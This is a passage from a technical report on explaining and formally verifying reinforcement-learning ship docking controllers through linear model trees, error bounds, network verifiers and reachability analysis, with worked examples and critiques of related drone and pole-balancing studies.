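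Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for developers and operators. A developer works with a simulator, has plenty of time and wants to find unusual cases. An operator watches a real ship, follows many other sources of information and may have to decide quickly whether to intervene.

The developer's display plots every attribution, state and command over time, and shades the difference between the tree's and the network's commands. The operator's display shows the ship in the harbour, with the thruster commands and the resulting total force and moment drawn on it. It combines the attributions into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The program sums each input's absolute attributions over all five commands, then adds up these totals within each group.

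This makes the display easier to read, but the sums can mislead. The attributions for each command total 100%, so the angle of an idle thruster counts as much as the force of one at full power. The groups also differ in size. If all eight inputs were equally important, velocity would get 37.5% because it combines three of them, while heading would get only 12.5%. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the operator can't see whether the obstacle made the ship slow down or speed up. Gjærum and colleagues also warn that a high importance for velocity doesn't mean the ship is moving fast.

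The researchers had not tested either display on users and recommended doing so. The operator's display also has nothing equivalent to the shading in the developer's display, although an operator has more need to know when the tree and the network disagree.

Research on collision avoidance has started from the navigator's work instead. For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators and developed a display in workshops with five. Slides from DNV (2023) on the same line of work list the information to show: detected objects, the risk picture, planned actions and their execution. Showing the planned path lets an operator see a mistake before the ship carries it out, which an attribution for the current command can't do.

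### Whether explanations help people

Most of the evidence on the effects of explanations comes from cars. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, noted a lack of tests on vessels and reviewed 25 studies of explanations in autonomous vehicles. Of the 14 studies that measured trust, five found a significant increase, and two found a significant increase that depended on the timing of the explanation or the perceived risk. Six found no significant increase, one found no effect, and none found a decrease. Many of the studies were small, with a median of 40 participants, so some could have missed a real effect.

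The results for understanding look better, since all six studies that measured it found a significant improvement. However, five of them used questionnaires that the researchers wrote and did not validate. Participants may also feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do.

A few of the studies also measured behaviour. In one, drivers who had received explanations of the system's limitations reacted faster and steered more safely when the system failed. In another, explanations led drivers to watch the road less and do better at a secondary task. That might be a benefit in a car that rarely needs help but would be a serious drawback for an operator whose job is to notice when a docking goes wrong.

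DNV's slides quote a 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues that found a "promising effect" of transparency on operators' performance without added mental workload. The finding is encouraging for ships, but it concerns transparency in general and doesn't show that operators would benefit from attributions that jump between leaves or come from an inaccurate tree.

More trust is also not always safer. SINTEF's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, a presentation on seafarers who use automatic crossing and docking systems, describes high trust and sometimes excessive reliance. Trust grew gradually as the seafarers saw the systems perform well. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes a less trusting group. Aalberg and Kongsvik analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and identified 12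 concerns, including unreliable automation, emergencies and the loss of seafarers' own skills. Clearer communication and a chance to try the systems might ease some of these concerns, but explaining individual commands would do little about a power failure or a shortage of crew.

### Which explanations assurance needs

In 2019, Glomsrud and colleagues at DNV GL (now DNV) argued that trustworthy AI is a broader concept than explainable AI. According to Ranjan and colleagues' summary of the argument, trustworthiness depends on giving different users the types of explanation they need. An explanation that satisfies a developer may therefore be no use to an operator or a surveyor.

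Gjærum and colleagues cite this work when they say that attributions could be part of technical assurance, and they accept that attributions are not a full explanation. An accident investigator could use attributions to study a particular command, after checking that the tree and the network agreed at that moment. A surveyor who has to approve the ship needs to know about commands the network hasn't given yet, such as whether it could ever accelerate towards the quay at close range. The surveyor would learn more from the leaf formulas and the limits of the region where each one applies.

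## Proving safety properties of the tree

To find out whether a ship could ever accelerate towards the quay, a surveyor has to consider every state in a region. For a linear model tree, a computer can answer this question exactly by checking the leaves one at a time. Proving that a ship steered by the tree will stay clear of the quay is much harder. Neither proof by itself covers the neural network.

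### Checking one leaf

The engineer first has to express the requirement in terms of the tree's inputs and outputs. "Don't accelerate towards the quay when close to it" could become "thrust ≤ 0 whenever the distance is at most 20 metres", where positive thrust pushes the ship forward.

Take an invented leaf that covers distances d from 10 to 20 metres and speeds u from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, with thrust in kilonewtons given by

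thrust = 2d − 40u + 5.

Thrust rises with distance d and falls with speed u, so it is highest at the greatest distance and the lowest speed. At d = 20 and u = 0.5, it is 40 − 20 + 5 = 25 kN. The requirement therefore fails, and this state is a counterexample. At 20 metres, the thrust is 45 − 40u, which reaches zero at 1.125 m/s. At that speed or faster, the leaf commands no forward thrust at any distance it covers.

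The failure may not be dangerous. A ship moving at 0.5 m/s, 20 metres from its berth, might need some forward thrust to get there. In that case the requirement is too strict, and the engineer could replace it with one that this leaf satisfies, forbidding forward thrust only above 1.2 m/s.

The same method works for any number of inputs. If input j lies between aⱼ and bⱼ in a leaf, the highest value of w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_F·x_F is

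w₀ + Σⱼ max(wⱼaⱼ, wⱼbⱼ).

The 312-leaf docking tree has 1,560 such formulas, one per command in each leaf, and a computer can check them all in well under a second. One useful check is whether any leaf can command more than a thruster can deliver. The network's hyperbolic tangent keeps its commands within range, but a fitted linear formula has no such limit.

The tree doesn't always supply the limits aⱼ and bⱼ. The shallowest leaf of the 312-leaf tree is only three tests deep, so at least five of the eight inputs have no limits there. The engineer has to take the missing limits from the approved operating conditions.

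The formula also treats the inputs as independent, so a leaf can fail because of a state that never occurs. Suppose a ship in the invented leaf always moves at d/15 m/s or faster. At 20 metres, its speed is then at least 1.33 m/s, which rules out the failing state. A linear program, which maximises a linear formula under linear limits, now finds a highest thrust of −1.7 kN, at 10 metres and 0.67 m/s. The whole leaf passes, but only if the speed assumption is true, and proving that requires a model of how the ship moves.

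Requirements on the total force are harder to prove because a thruster's sideways force is f sin α, which isn't linear even when the leaf's formulas for the force f and angle α are. The engineer can still calculate bounds on it. If f stays between 10 and 20 kN and α between −10 and 30 degrees, the sideways force stays between −3.5 and 10 kN. The true range may be narrower, since the greatest force and the greatest angle may occur in different states. Dividing the leaf into smaller boxes gives tighter bounds.

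### Why the closed loop is harder

A docking takes hundreds of commands, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) warns that a controller can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate. Even a leaf that always commands reverse thrust may not stop a ship that enters the leaf's region too fast.

Proving safety requires tracking whole sets of states through the tree and the ship's equations of motion, step by step. The tree's thresholds split each set into pieces that receive different commands. If every piece spreads across two leaves at each step, one set becomes 1,024 pieces after 10 steps and more than a million after 20, and the docking approach takes about 800 steps.

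A verifier can discard duplicate pieces, but no method avoids the problem in general. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023) that without a time limit, the safety of a tree-controlled system is undecidable even with the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. With a time limit, deciding safety is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for problems of that class. These are worst-case results, so a particular tree may still be easy to verify.

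A tree can be harder to analyse in the closed loop than a network. Schilling and colleagues point out that neural controllers typically give similar commands in similar states, which helps methods that follow sets of states. A tree's commands can jump at any threshold, even when its leaves hold linear formulas.

The ship's motion adds another difficulty. In the standard equations, which Mahesh, Paine and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis*, use for a small vessel, the position changes as

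dx/dt = u cos θ − v sin θ and dy/dt = u sin θ + v cos θ,

where θ is the heading, u the forward speed and v the sideways speed. Measuring distances along the ship's own axes, as the docking tree does, removes the sines and cosines of the heading from the position equations but introduces products, such as rate of turn times distance. The thruster angles bring in further sines and cosines. The closed loop is therefore not piecewise linear, although the tree is. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, describe the same obstacle for neural controllers: methods that check a network's inputs and outputs with piecewise-linear constraints can't capture nonlinear motion.

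*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares two ways of handling many steps. The first writes out all the steps as one large set of conditions, and a solver searches for a starting state that leads to a violation. The second computes a box around all the states reachable after a few steps, then repeats the process from that box. The second method is often more practical, but its boxes can include states the ship can't reach. Suppose the ship starts anywhere in the invented leaf and coasts towards the berth for 5 seconds. Its distance is then between 2.5 and 17.5 metres, and its speed is still between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. The box therefore includes a ship 17.5 metres away moving at 1.5 m/s, although a ship at that speed can be at most 12.5 metres away. The verifier has to include this impossible state in later steps, so it may report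 a collision that could never happen.

Checking only at each control step can cause the opposite error. Schilling and colleagues show how a drone can be inside its safety corridor at every step but briefly leave it between steps. Their algorithm also covers the time between steps.

| Tool | What it could check for a docking tree | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | The highest thrust in a leaf under linear limits on the inputs | Handles one leaf and one linear quantity at a time |
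| Mixed-integer programming | Whether any sequence of leaves leads to an unsafe state within a few steps | Needs yes-or-no variables for leaves at every step, and a linear approximation of the motion |
| Satisfiability solvers | Whether any start violates a requirement within a few steps | The conditions grow with every step, and nonlinear arithmetic is slow |
| Reachability analysis | Which states the ship could be in after each step | Sets multiply, and approximations add unreachable states |
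| Probabilistic model checking | How likely a collision is during one docking | Needs a finite number of states and known probabilities |

### What VIPER's proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues verified several trees in 2018, all for small problems. Their most complete proof was for a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. They used VIPER to copy a neural network into a tree of 31 nodes, then proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the tree never loses, however long the game lasts.

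The first attempt at a proof failed because Z3, a satisfiability solver, found that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units solved the problem. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

The original network did not have this flaw, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other flaws in it. Adding the test may therefore have made the tree more like the network. If the flaw had come from the network, the same repair would have hidden it from anyone who studied only the tree.

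Their other proofs were narrower. For a cart that balances a pole while moving to the right, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for 10 steps and with a linear approximation of the motion. They also proved that a three-node tree with linear leaves, which copies a conventional controller, returns the cart and pole to rest after small disturbances. Neither the network trained to balance the pole nor the tree copied from it was stable in this sense.

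Bastani and colleagues also compared how long it takes to check trees and networks. For a 769-node tree that plays the full version of Pong, computing how far the state could change before the action changed took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, a network verifier of the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states of a comparable network and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Trees have a large advantage here, but only for checking single commands, not the closed loop.

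### Longer proofs of small trees

The 10-step check turned out to be far too short. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) used VIPER to extract 21 trees for the standard pole-balancing task and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. None passed, and simulation found real failures in 20 of them. The three trees with the highest scores had all passed the 10-step check. One of these three failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed its failures.

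König and colleagues' verifier tracks boxes of states, splitting them at the tree's thresholds and rounding every calculation outwards, so it can prove a tree safe but can also raise false alarms. They also used the regions that led to failures as starting points for further training. For trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, rather than to copy a network, this raised the average proof length from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. In 40 of 48 runs, the verifier ran out of memory before it could go further.

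The method worked better on the hill-climbing car, which has only two state variables. In 53 of 60 runs, König and colleagues obtained a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. The pole-balancing task has four state variables and two possible commands, while a docking ship has six state variables and five continuous commands. A proof for the whole docking approach is probably beyond this verifier, but one for the last few metres might be feasible.

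Further training makes sense if the tree will steer the ship. But it isn't designed to keep the tree similar to the network, so a developer who wants to use the tree as a surrogate would have to measure its fidelity again.

### The closest results for marine vehicles

The NTNU group used its docking trees for explanations and simulations and did not try to prove them safe. The closest maritime proof is in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), which verified a neural controller directly, without a tree, for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds, during which the network gives 15 commands.

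The proof uses a linear model of the vehicle. It holds only for certain starting distances and headings, and only if the vehicle behaves as the model predicts. Ruchkin and colleagues tested these conditions in a more detailed simulator, where a fin sometimes got stuck. When the conditions did not hold, the vehicle had a 6% chance of staying safe. A proof for a docking tree would depend just as much on its model of the ship.

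Other maritime work concerns conventional controllers, so it doesn't prove anything about a tree copied from a ship's neural controller. Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify properties of a vehicle that switches between several control modes. They describe this as work in progress. Mahesh and colleagues computed the reachable positions of a real vessel on the Charles River while it was moving, but its controller was neither a tree nor a trained neural network.

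### Drone controllers checked as trees

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled neural networks for simulated drones into decision trees, verified a model of the trees, and then simulated the original networks to check whether the results held for them.

In the task, a team of drones has 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone moves one cell or stays where it is, and sends one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells. Most results are for teams of five.

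Farooq and Iqbal trained one plain decision tree per drone, each with about 1,800 leaves, on a total of 100,000 recorded decisions. Using the 14 values that each drone observes, the trees matched the network's action in 78.2% of new states. Adding features designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 97.9%.

The researchers then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with a finite number of states. They rewrote all the tests in whole-number arithmetic. For example, "distance at most 3.5 cells" became "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid. To account for disagreement between the tree and the network, the model follows the tree at each leaf with a probability estimated from held-out examples, and otherwise picks another action at random.

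A model of all five drones would have had too many states, so PRISM analysed two at a time. Random movement patterns, estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, stood in for the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal then added up the collision probabilities of all the pairs:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide).

This sum is a valid upper limit if the probability for each pair is correct. A team of five has 10 pairs, and a team of seven has 21. The full analysis took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

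The model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The table shows the main results for five drones. Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original networks in 10,000 runs but reported results for only six requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Tree model | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
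| Keeping a minimum separation | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | At most 2% | 0.8% | Not reported |
| Staying connected | At least 90% | 94.3% | Not reported |
| Capturing at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% (failed) | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Taking different roles | At least 75% | 68.8% (failed) | Not reported |

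### Problems with the drone results

Farooq and Iqbal write that calibration error leaves the total collision probability for a team of seven drones well below the 1% limit, but their figures give a worst case of 2.09%. They calculate a collision probability of 0.41% and a worst-case calibration error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, which adds 1.68 points for the team's 21 pairs. For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1%, also above the limit.

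Multiplying 0.08 points by the number of pairs probably overstates the error, perhaps by a lot, because that figure is how much the total collision probability shifted in a test with half the calibration data. But a shift seen in one test isn't a proven worst case, so the paper doesn't establish that the total stays below 1%.

Two of the other results contradict each other. The model met the requirement to capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%, but its probability of capturing all targets was only 43.8%. These requirements describe the same event, because there are only three targets and both cover the same 200 steps. The contradiction raises doubts about how the researchers encoded the other requirements.

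The comparison with the networks is also weaker than the paper suggests. It covers only three of the five safety requirements. Farooq and Iqbal write that the differences lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but all three exceed the margins they list. For minimum separation, the difference is 0.6 points and the margin is 0.29. The differences are small, and the networks were slightly safer than the model each time, but this might not hold for another task.

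Farooq and Iqbal also report that 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when drones were within two cells of each other. How reassuring this is depends on how often drones get that close. If they do so in 1% of states, the trees would disagree with the networks in about 15% of those states, compared with 2.1% overall.

### What the tree proof adds to simulation

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they verified a model, not the networks. They rely on simulation to connect the two because their general bound, which multiplies the disagreement rate by the number of steps, is too loose to help. But the simulation is enough to check the collision limit without trees or PRISM. If a rate of 0.2% means 20 collisions in 10,000 independent runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the networks' collision rate ends at about 0.3%, well below the 1% limit.

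A proof would be more valuable for very rare failures. Showing by simulation that a failure happens less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure. A model checker can calculate such a probability for the tree, but 10,000 simulated runs are too few to confirm that it also applies to the network. That would take an error bound or far more simulation.

A ship would need much stricter limits than the drones. If 0.3% of dockings ended in a collision, a ferry that docks 20 times a day would have one about every 17 days. Its model would also be much larger. One-metre cells over an area of 400 by 400 metres, headings in steps of 5 degrees and 20 values for each of the three velocities give about 92 billion combinations, while the largest model that Farooq and Iqbal report has 9.87 million states. Many of these combinations could never occur, but rounding the ship's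 continuous motion to cells would introduce errors that a drone moving on a grid doesn't have.

A failed check on the tree can still show a developer which states to test in the network. The leaf in the invented example failed at 20 metres and 0.5 m/s, and computing the network's command for that state takes a fraction of a second. If the network also commands forward thrust there, it violates the requirement. Otherwise the error is in the tree, though the network could still violate the requirement elsewhere in the leaf.

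## Making a proof about the tree count for the network

A proof about the tree is harder to apply to the network than a single counterexample is, because the proof covers infinitely many states and the network may behave differently from the tree in any of them. The developer can limit the difference between the two and show that the ship tolerates it, build a tree that matches the network exactly, let the tree steer instead of the network, or verify the network itself.

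### Counting disagreements

For controllers that choose from a short list of actions, a simple argument connects the two. Start the tree and the network in the same state, with the same wind and sensor noise. As long as they choose the same actions, their runs are identical, so the network can only fail where the tree succeeds if they disagree at least once. The probability of a disagreement within H steps is at most H times the average disagreement rate per step, δ. Therefore

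P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H·δ.

The rate δ must be an average over the states the network reaches in service, so a rate measured on other data may not be valid here.

The drone study by Farooq and Iqbal shows how weak this bound is. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the bound adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the tree's failure probability, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The tree's collision probability is 0.3%, so to keep the total under the 1% limit, the disagreement rate would have to be below (1% − 0.3%) / 200 = 0.0035%, or about one step in 29,000. A team of five drones makes 1,000 decisions, any of which could separate the two runs, so the rate would have to be below 0.0007%.

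The bound is so loose because it counts every disagreement as a failure. Suppose instead that taking one action that differs from the tree's, then following the tree, raises the probability of failure by at most q. The added term is then H·δ·q. For a single controller with the drones' disagreement rate, a q of 0.17% would be small enough. A model checker could calculate q for the tree's model, since it can compute the probability of failure from any state. However, q is large wherever one wrong action causes a collision, so the developer would need a much lower disagreement rate in those states.

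Measuring a very low disagreement rate doesn't help much either. Confirming a rate below 0.0035% takes about 86,000 independent decisions without a disagreement. The developer has to run the network to collect them, and the same runs show directly how often it fails. The bound is mainly useful when the developer can prove a limit on δ instead of estimating it.

None of this works for the docking network, because thrust is continuous. The tree and the network almost never command exactly the same force, so their disagreement rate is close to 100%. For continuous commands, the size of the difference matters more than how often it occurs.

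### Treating the error as a disturbance

Suppose an engineer knows that the network's command differs from the tree's by at most ε everywhere in a region. This error affects the ship like a gust of wind of limited strength. If the engineer proves that the tree keeps the ship safe under every sequence of errors no larger than ε, the proof also covers the network, because the network's actual errors form one of those sequences. The proof must also show that the ship stays in the region where the error bound holds.

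A constant error of 3.55 kN, the 312-leaf tree's average error for the first stern force, would accelerate a hypothetical 500-tonne vessel at 0.0071 m/s². Without correction, the vessel would drift ½ × 0.0071 × 60² ≈ 13 metres in a minute. If the controller pushed it back with an acceleration of 0.01 m/s² for every metre it was off its path, the vessel would settle where the two accelerations balance, 0.0071 / 0.01 ≈ 0.7 metres from the path.

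A real error would vary, so a proof has to allow for the worst pattern. If the controller damps the motion just enough to prevent overshooting, no pattern is worse than a constant error. With a tenth of that damping, an error that changes direction at the worst moments could make the ship swing up to 4.5 metres off its path.

| Error bound | Drift in 60 s without correction | Largest offset, well damped | Largest offset, a tenth of that damping |
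|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 kN | 13 m | 0.7 m | 4.5 m |
| 10 kN | 36 m | 2 m | 13 m |
| 50 kN | 180 m | 10 m | 64 m |

The tree's largest error is probably well above the 3.55 kN average. If this ship had to stay within 2 metres of its path, the error bound could be at most 10 kN, even with good damping.

The tree's jumps limit how small the error bound can be. The network's output is continuous, so if the tree's thrust jumps by 20 kN at a leaf boundary, the tree must be wrong by at least 10 kN on one side of it. The invented tree from the start of this report makes such a jump at 50 metres and 2 m/s, so no error bound below 10 kN can hold there, whichever network the tree copies. An engineer can calculate the largest jump from the tree alone and may find the tree unsuitable before doing any work on the network.

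### Computing an error bound

An engineer can bound the error by combining samples with limits on how quickly the commands can change. Suppose the network's command changes by at most 3 kN per metre, and the formula in a leaf by at most 1 kN per metre. The engineer samples the leaf so densely that every state is within half a metre of a sample, and finds errors of at most 2 kN at the samples. The error anywhere in the leaf is then at most 2 + (3 + 1) × 0.5 = 4 kN. The general bound is ε = ε₀ + (L_N + L_T)·r, where ε₀ is the largest error at a sample, r is the largest distance to a sample, and L_N and L_T are the steepest slopes, or Lipschitz constants, of the network and the leaf formula.

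In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) apply this method to networks that imitate a predictive controller. At every step, a predictive controller uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead, then carries out the first command of the plan. Planning is slow, so the researchers train a network to give the same commands faster. They first decide how large the network's error may be and design the predictive controller to tolerate a disturbance of that size. They then calculate how densely they have to sample the predictive controller to keep the network's error within that limit.

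Their main test was a simulated chemical reactor with four measured concentrations and one command. They allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the command's range. The predictive controller had an estimated slope of 3.15, and they kept the network's slope below 3.5 during training. With an error of at most 0.01 at the samples, every state had to be within 0.006 of one, which required 6,417,883 samples. In 100 test runs with a total of 16,000 commands, the network's largest error was 0.00086, about 1/58 of the limit. Neither controller violated a constraint, and the network was 35 times faster.

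The guarantee depends on conditions that the researchers did not fully prove. They estimated the predictive controller's slope at 10,000 points, so it could be steeper between those points. Each state also needs a nearby sample in the same smooth region of the controller's behaviour, which dense sampling alone doesn't ensure. Allowing for errors also makes the controller more cautious. In a second example, a drone moving vertically, this allowance had cut the permitted altitude range by 31% and the speed range by 37% at the end of a 30-step plan.

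In the docking case, the roles are reversed, with the network as the original and the tree as the copy. The same formula applies, but the tree is now the controller that has to tolerate the error. The reactor needed about 67 sample points along each axis. Sampling the six independent docking inputs as densely would take 67⁶, or about 90 billion, points. A modern graphics card could compute the docking network's commands for all of them within hours. The network's slope is the greater obstacle, because PPO does nothing to limit it. If the docking network were ten times steeper than the reactor network, the points would have to be roughly ten times closer together along each axis, which would require about a million times as many.

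A neural network verifier can calculate an error bound without samples. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use one of the leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, for control problems. The verifier takes a function and a box of inputs, and calculates bounds on the function's output that hold everywhere in the box. This suits linear model trees well, because each leaf is a box. The engineer can subtract the leaf's formula from the network's output and use the verifier to bound the difference. The 312-leaf tree would need 1,560 such calculations, one for each command in each leaf.

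The verifier bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. For example, suppose a network has a single neuron that outputs max(0, x), for x between −1 and 3, and a leaf has the formula 0.75x + 0.375. In this range, the neuron's output lies between the lines 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. Subtracting the leaf formula from these lines gives −0.375 and 0.375, so the network and the leaf differ by at most 0.375.

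The bound is exact in this example, but in a network with hundreds of neurons, the gaps between the lines add up and the bound can become far too large. The verifier then divides the box and repeats the calculation for each part. In a smaller box, more neurons are either active or inactive throughout, and those neurons need no approximation.

### A tree that matches the network exactly

A tree that always gives the same output as the network needs no error bound. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, showed how to build one for ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions. Their algorithm uses the network's weights instead of recorded examples:

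1. Start with a single region that contains every possible input.
2. Find a neuron that is active in one part of the region and outputs zero in the rest, and split the region along the boundary between them.
3. Once no such neuron is left, every output is a linear formula. If different actions have the highest output in different parts of the region, split it between them.
4. When one action has the highest output everywhere in the region, make the region a leaf.

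The algorithm uses linear programs to find and discard branches that no input can reach. Its splits test weighted sums of the inputs, so the leaves are not boxes.

In the paper's smallest example, the network has one hidden neuron, which outputs max(0, x₁). The network's outputs for the three actions are 0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁), and it chooses the action with the highest output. The equivalent tree first tests whether x₁ is at most 0, then whether it is at most 0.001. The tree has three leaves and chooses the third action only when x₁ is above 0.001.

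Chang and colleagues suggest verifying the tree while the network continues to steer. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for the hill-climbing car, and up to twice as fast for the pole-balancing task. The advantage grew with the number of layers in the network. However, the problems were still small. When the solver had to consider all steps at once, it could not verify the hill-climbing network with a single hidden neuron beyond 38 steps within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). With the equivalent tree, it reached 64 steps in the same time. For the pole, it could not get past 10 steps with any controller. Checking the steps in small groups extended the analysis to 200 steps for the car and 25 for the pole.

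The size of the tree rules this method out for the whole docking network. Chang and colleagues proved that the number of nodes grows only polynomially with the width of the network's layers, but the power depends on the number of inputs and layers. Each of the 400 neurons in the docking network's first layer divides the eight-dimensional input space with a flat boundary. Together they can create as many as

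C(400, 0) + C(400, 1) + … + C(400, 8) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁶

regions, where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of 400. Storing one byte per region would take about 15 petabytes, and the second layer can divide each region further. The real network may have far fewer regions than this maximum, but even a billionth of it would be 15 million.

Continuous commands are a smaller problem, since each leaf could hold five linear formulas followed by the network's hyperbolic tangent. An exact tree might therefore be feasible for a small part of the task. If only 20 of the 800 neurons switched on or off in the last few metres before the berth, there would be at most 2²⁰, or about a million, regions. A verifier could count the neurons that switch there. Proof tools could use a tree with a million leaves, but it would be too large for anyone to read, so it wouldn't help a surveyor.

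### Letting the tree steer

If the tree steers the ship, a proof about the tree is a proof about the controller. The best-known general argument for this approach comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can understand instead of on explanations of models they can't. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) quote the claim by Rudin and colleagues that "understandable models have understandable flaws" and warn that explanations added afterwards can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

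The argument is strongest when a transparent model is as accurate as the network. Vidal and Ferry describe the Rashomon effect, named by the statistician Leo Breiman, in which many different models perform almost equally well on the same task, so a developer may be able to choose a transparent one. The effect is often observed, but it doesn't guarantee that every task has a transparent model as good as the best network. Many of the survey's examples are also predictions about people, such as whether someone will commit another crime, whereas a ship's controller gives hundreds of commands in a row, each of which affects the next.

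The results for ships are mixed. Carbone copied a path-following network into trees with linear or quadratic formulas in their leaves. The network was trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous commands. The linear trees performed only slightly worse than the network, and Carbone considered them possible replacements. In docking, however, the 681-leaf tree that Gjærum and colleagues built failed about 3% more often than the network, which could mean three more failures in every 100 dockings.

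This doesn't show that every tree would dock worse. The 681-leaf tree had the largest command errors of the docking trees, and the algorithm fitted it to copy the network's commands, not to dock the ship. Further training with the tree in control might close some of the gap.

If the tree replaced the network, the commands sent to the ship would also jump at leaf boundaries. If the ship hovered around the invented tree's 50-metre line at 2 m/s, the thrust could switch between zero and 20 kN from one step to the next. The developer could blend neighbouring formulas near their boundary, but would then have to verify the blended controller. Using the tree as the controller removes the need for an error bound, but the closed-loop proof remains as hard as before.

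### Verifying the network directly

Direct verification checks the network itself, without a tree. Network verifiers have improved considerably since Bastani and colleagues compared them with trees in 2018. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics card. It also handles sines, cosines, products and hyperbolic tangents, so an engineer can verify the network and the ship's equations of motion together as one function.

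The verifier usually works in three stages. It first searches for a counterexample by adjusting many trial inputs towards a violation. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole box. If these are too loose, it divides the box and repeats the calculation until it has verified every part or found a counterexample. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

When a requirement concerns single commands, the verifier can check the network alone. For example, an engineer could ask whether the docking network ever commands forward thrust when the vessel is within 20 metres of the berth and moving faster than 1.2 m/s. A proof that it never does would apply to the controller that actually steers the vessel.

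Requirements on the closed loop are harder, but the engineer can sometimes avoid following the ship step by step. One method uses a barrier function, which measures how far the ship is from becoming unsafe. Suppose the invented 500-tonne vessel can always brake at 0.05 m/s². From a speed u, it needs u²/(2 × 0.05) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 1 m/s. A suitable barrier function is

h = d − u²/(2 × 0.05),

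where d is the distance to the quay. The ship can still stop in time as long as h is zero or more. If the network always brakes at 0.05 m/s² or harder when h reaches zero, h never becomes negative, however long the docking takes. The vessel would need 25 kN of reverse thrust for this, ignoring water resistance.

The engineer can now have the verifier check one step instead of 800. The condition Li and colleagues use also covers states where h is positive. There, h may fall, but no faster than a rate proportional to its current value. A real proof would need a margin because the network gives commands at intervals and the ship keeps moving between them. It would also have to cover sideways motion, turning and wind, which makes a suitable barrier function much harder to find. Li and colleagues describe ways to train the controller together with the function used to prove it safe, but this produces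 a new network.

The number of inputs remains a limitation. Dividing the range of each of a ship's six state variables into 16 parts gives 16.8 million boxes, which a graphics card can process in batches. Using 64 parts each gives 69 billion. The verifier divides only the boxes it can't settle, so the real number may be much smaller, but nobody can know this before running it.

Sensor errors add another difficulty, because the network may receive a slightly wrong position. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses a verifier to calculate the range of commands a network could give in each state if the measurements were off by up to a given amount. It then works backwards from the collision states to find every state from which the worst combination of commands and disturbances would lead to a collision.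 The paper applies the method to a taxiing aircraft and a rover.

Their method avoids much of the error that builds up when a verifier encloses the reachable states in simple shapes at each step. It could also extend a proof about the tree to the network, if the engineer used the tree's command plus or minus a proved error bound as the range of possible commands. But standard solvers store their results on a grid, and a docking ship with six state variables would need 15.6 billion grid points at 50 values per variable.

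### Repairing a network that fails

When verification finds a real violation, the usual remedy is to retrain the network, but this can introduce new failures elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the commands involved in a failure. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into many small boxes, or cells, and give one fixed command in each.

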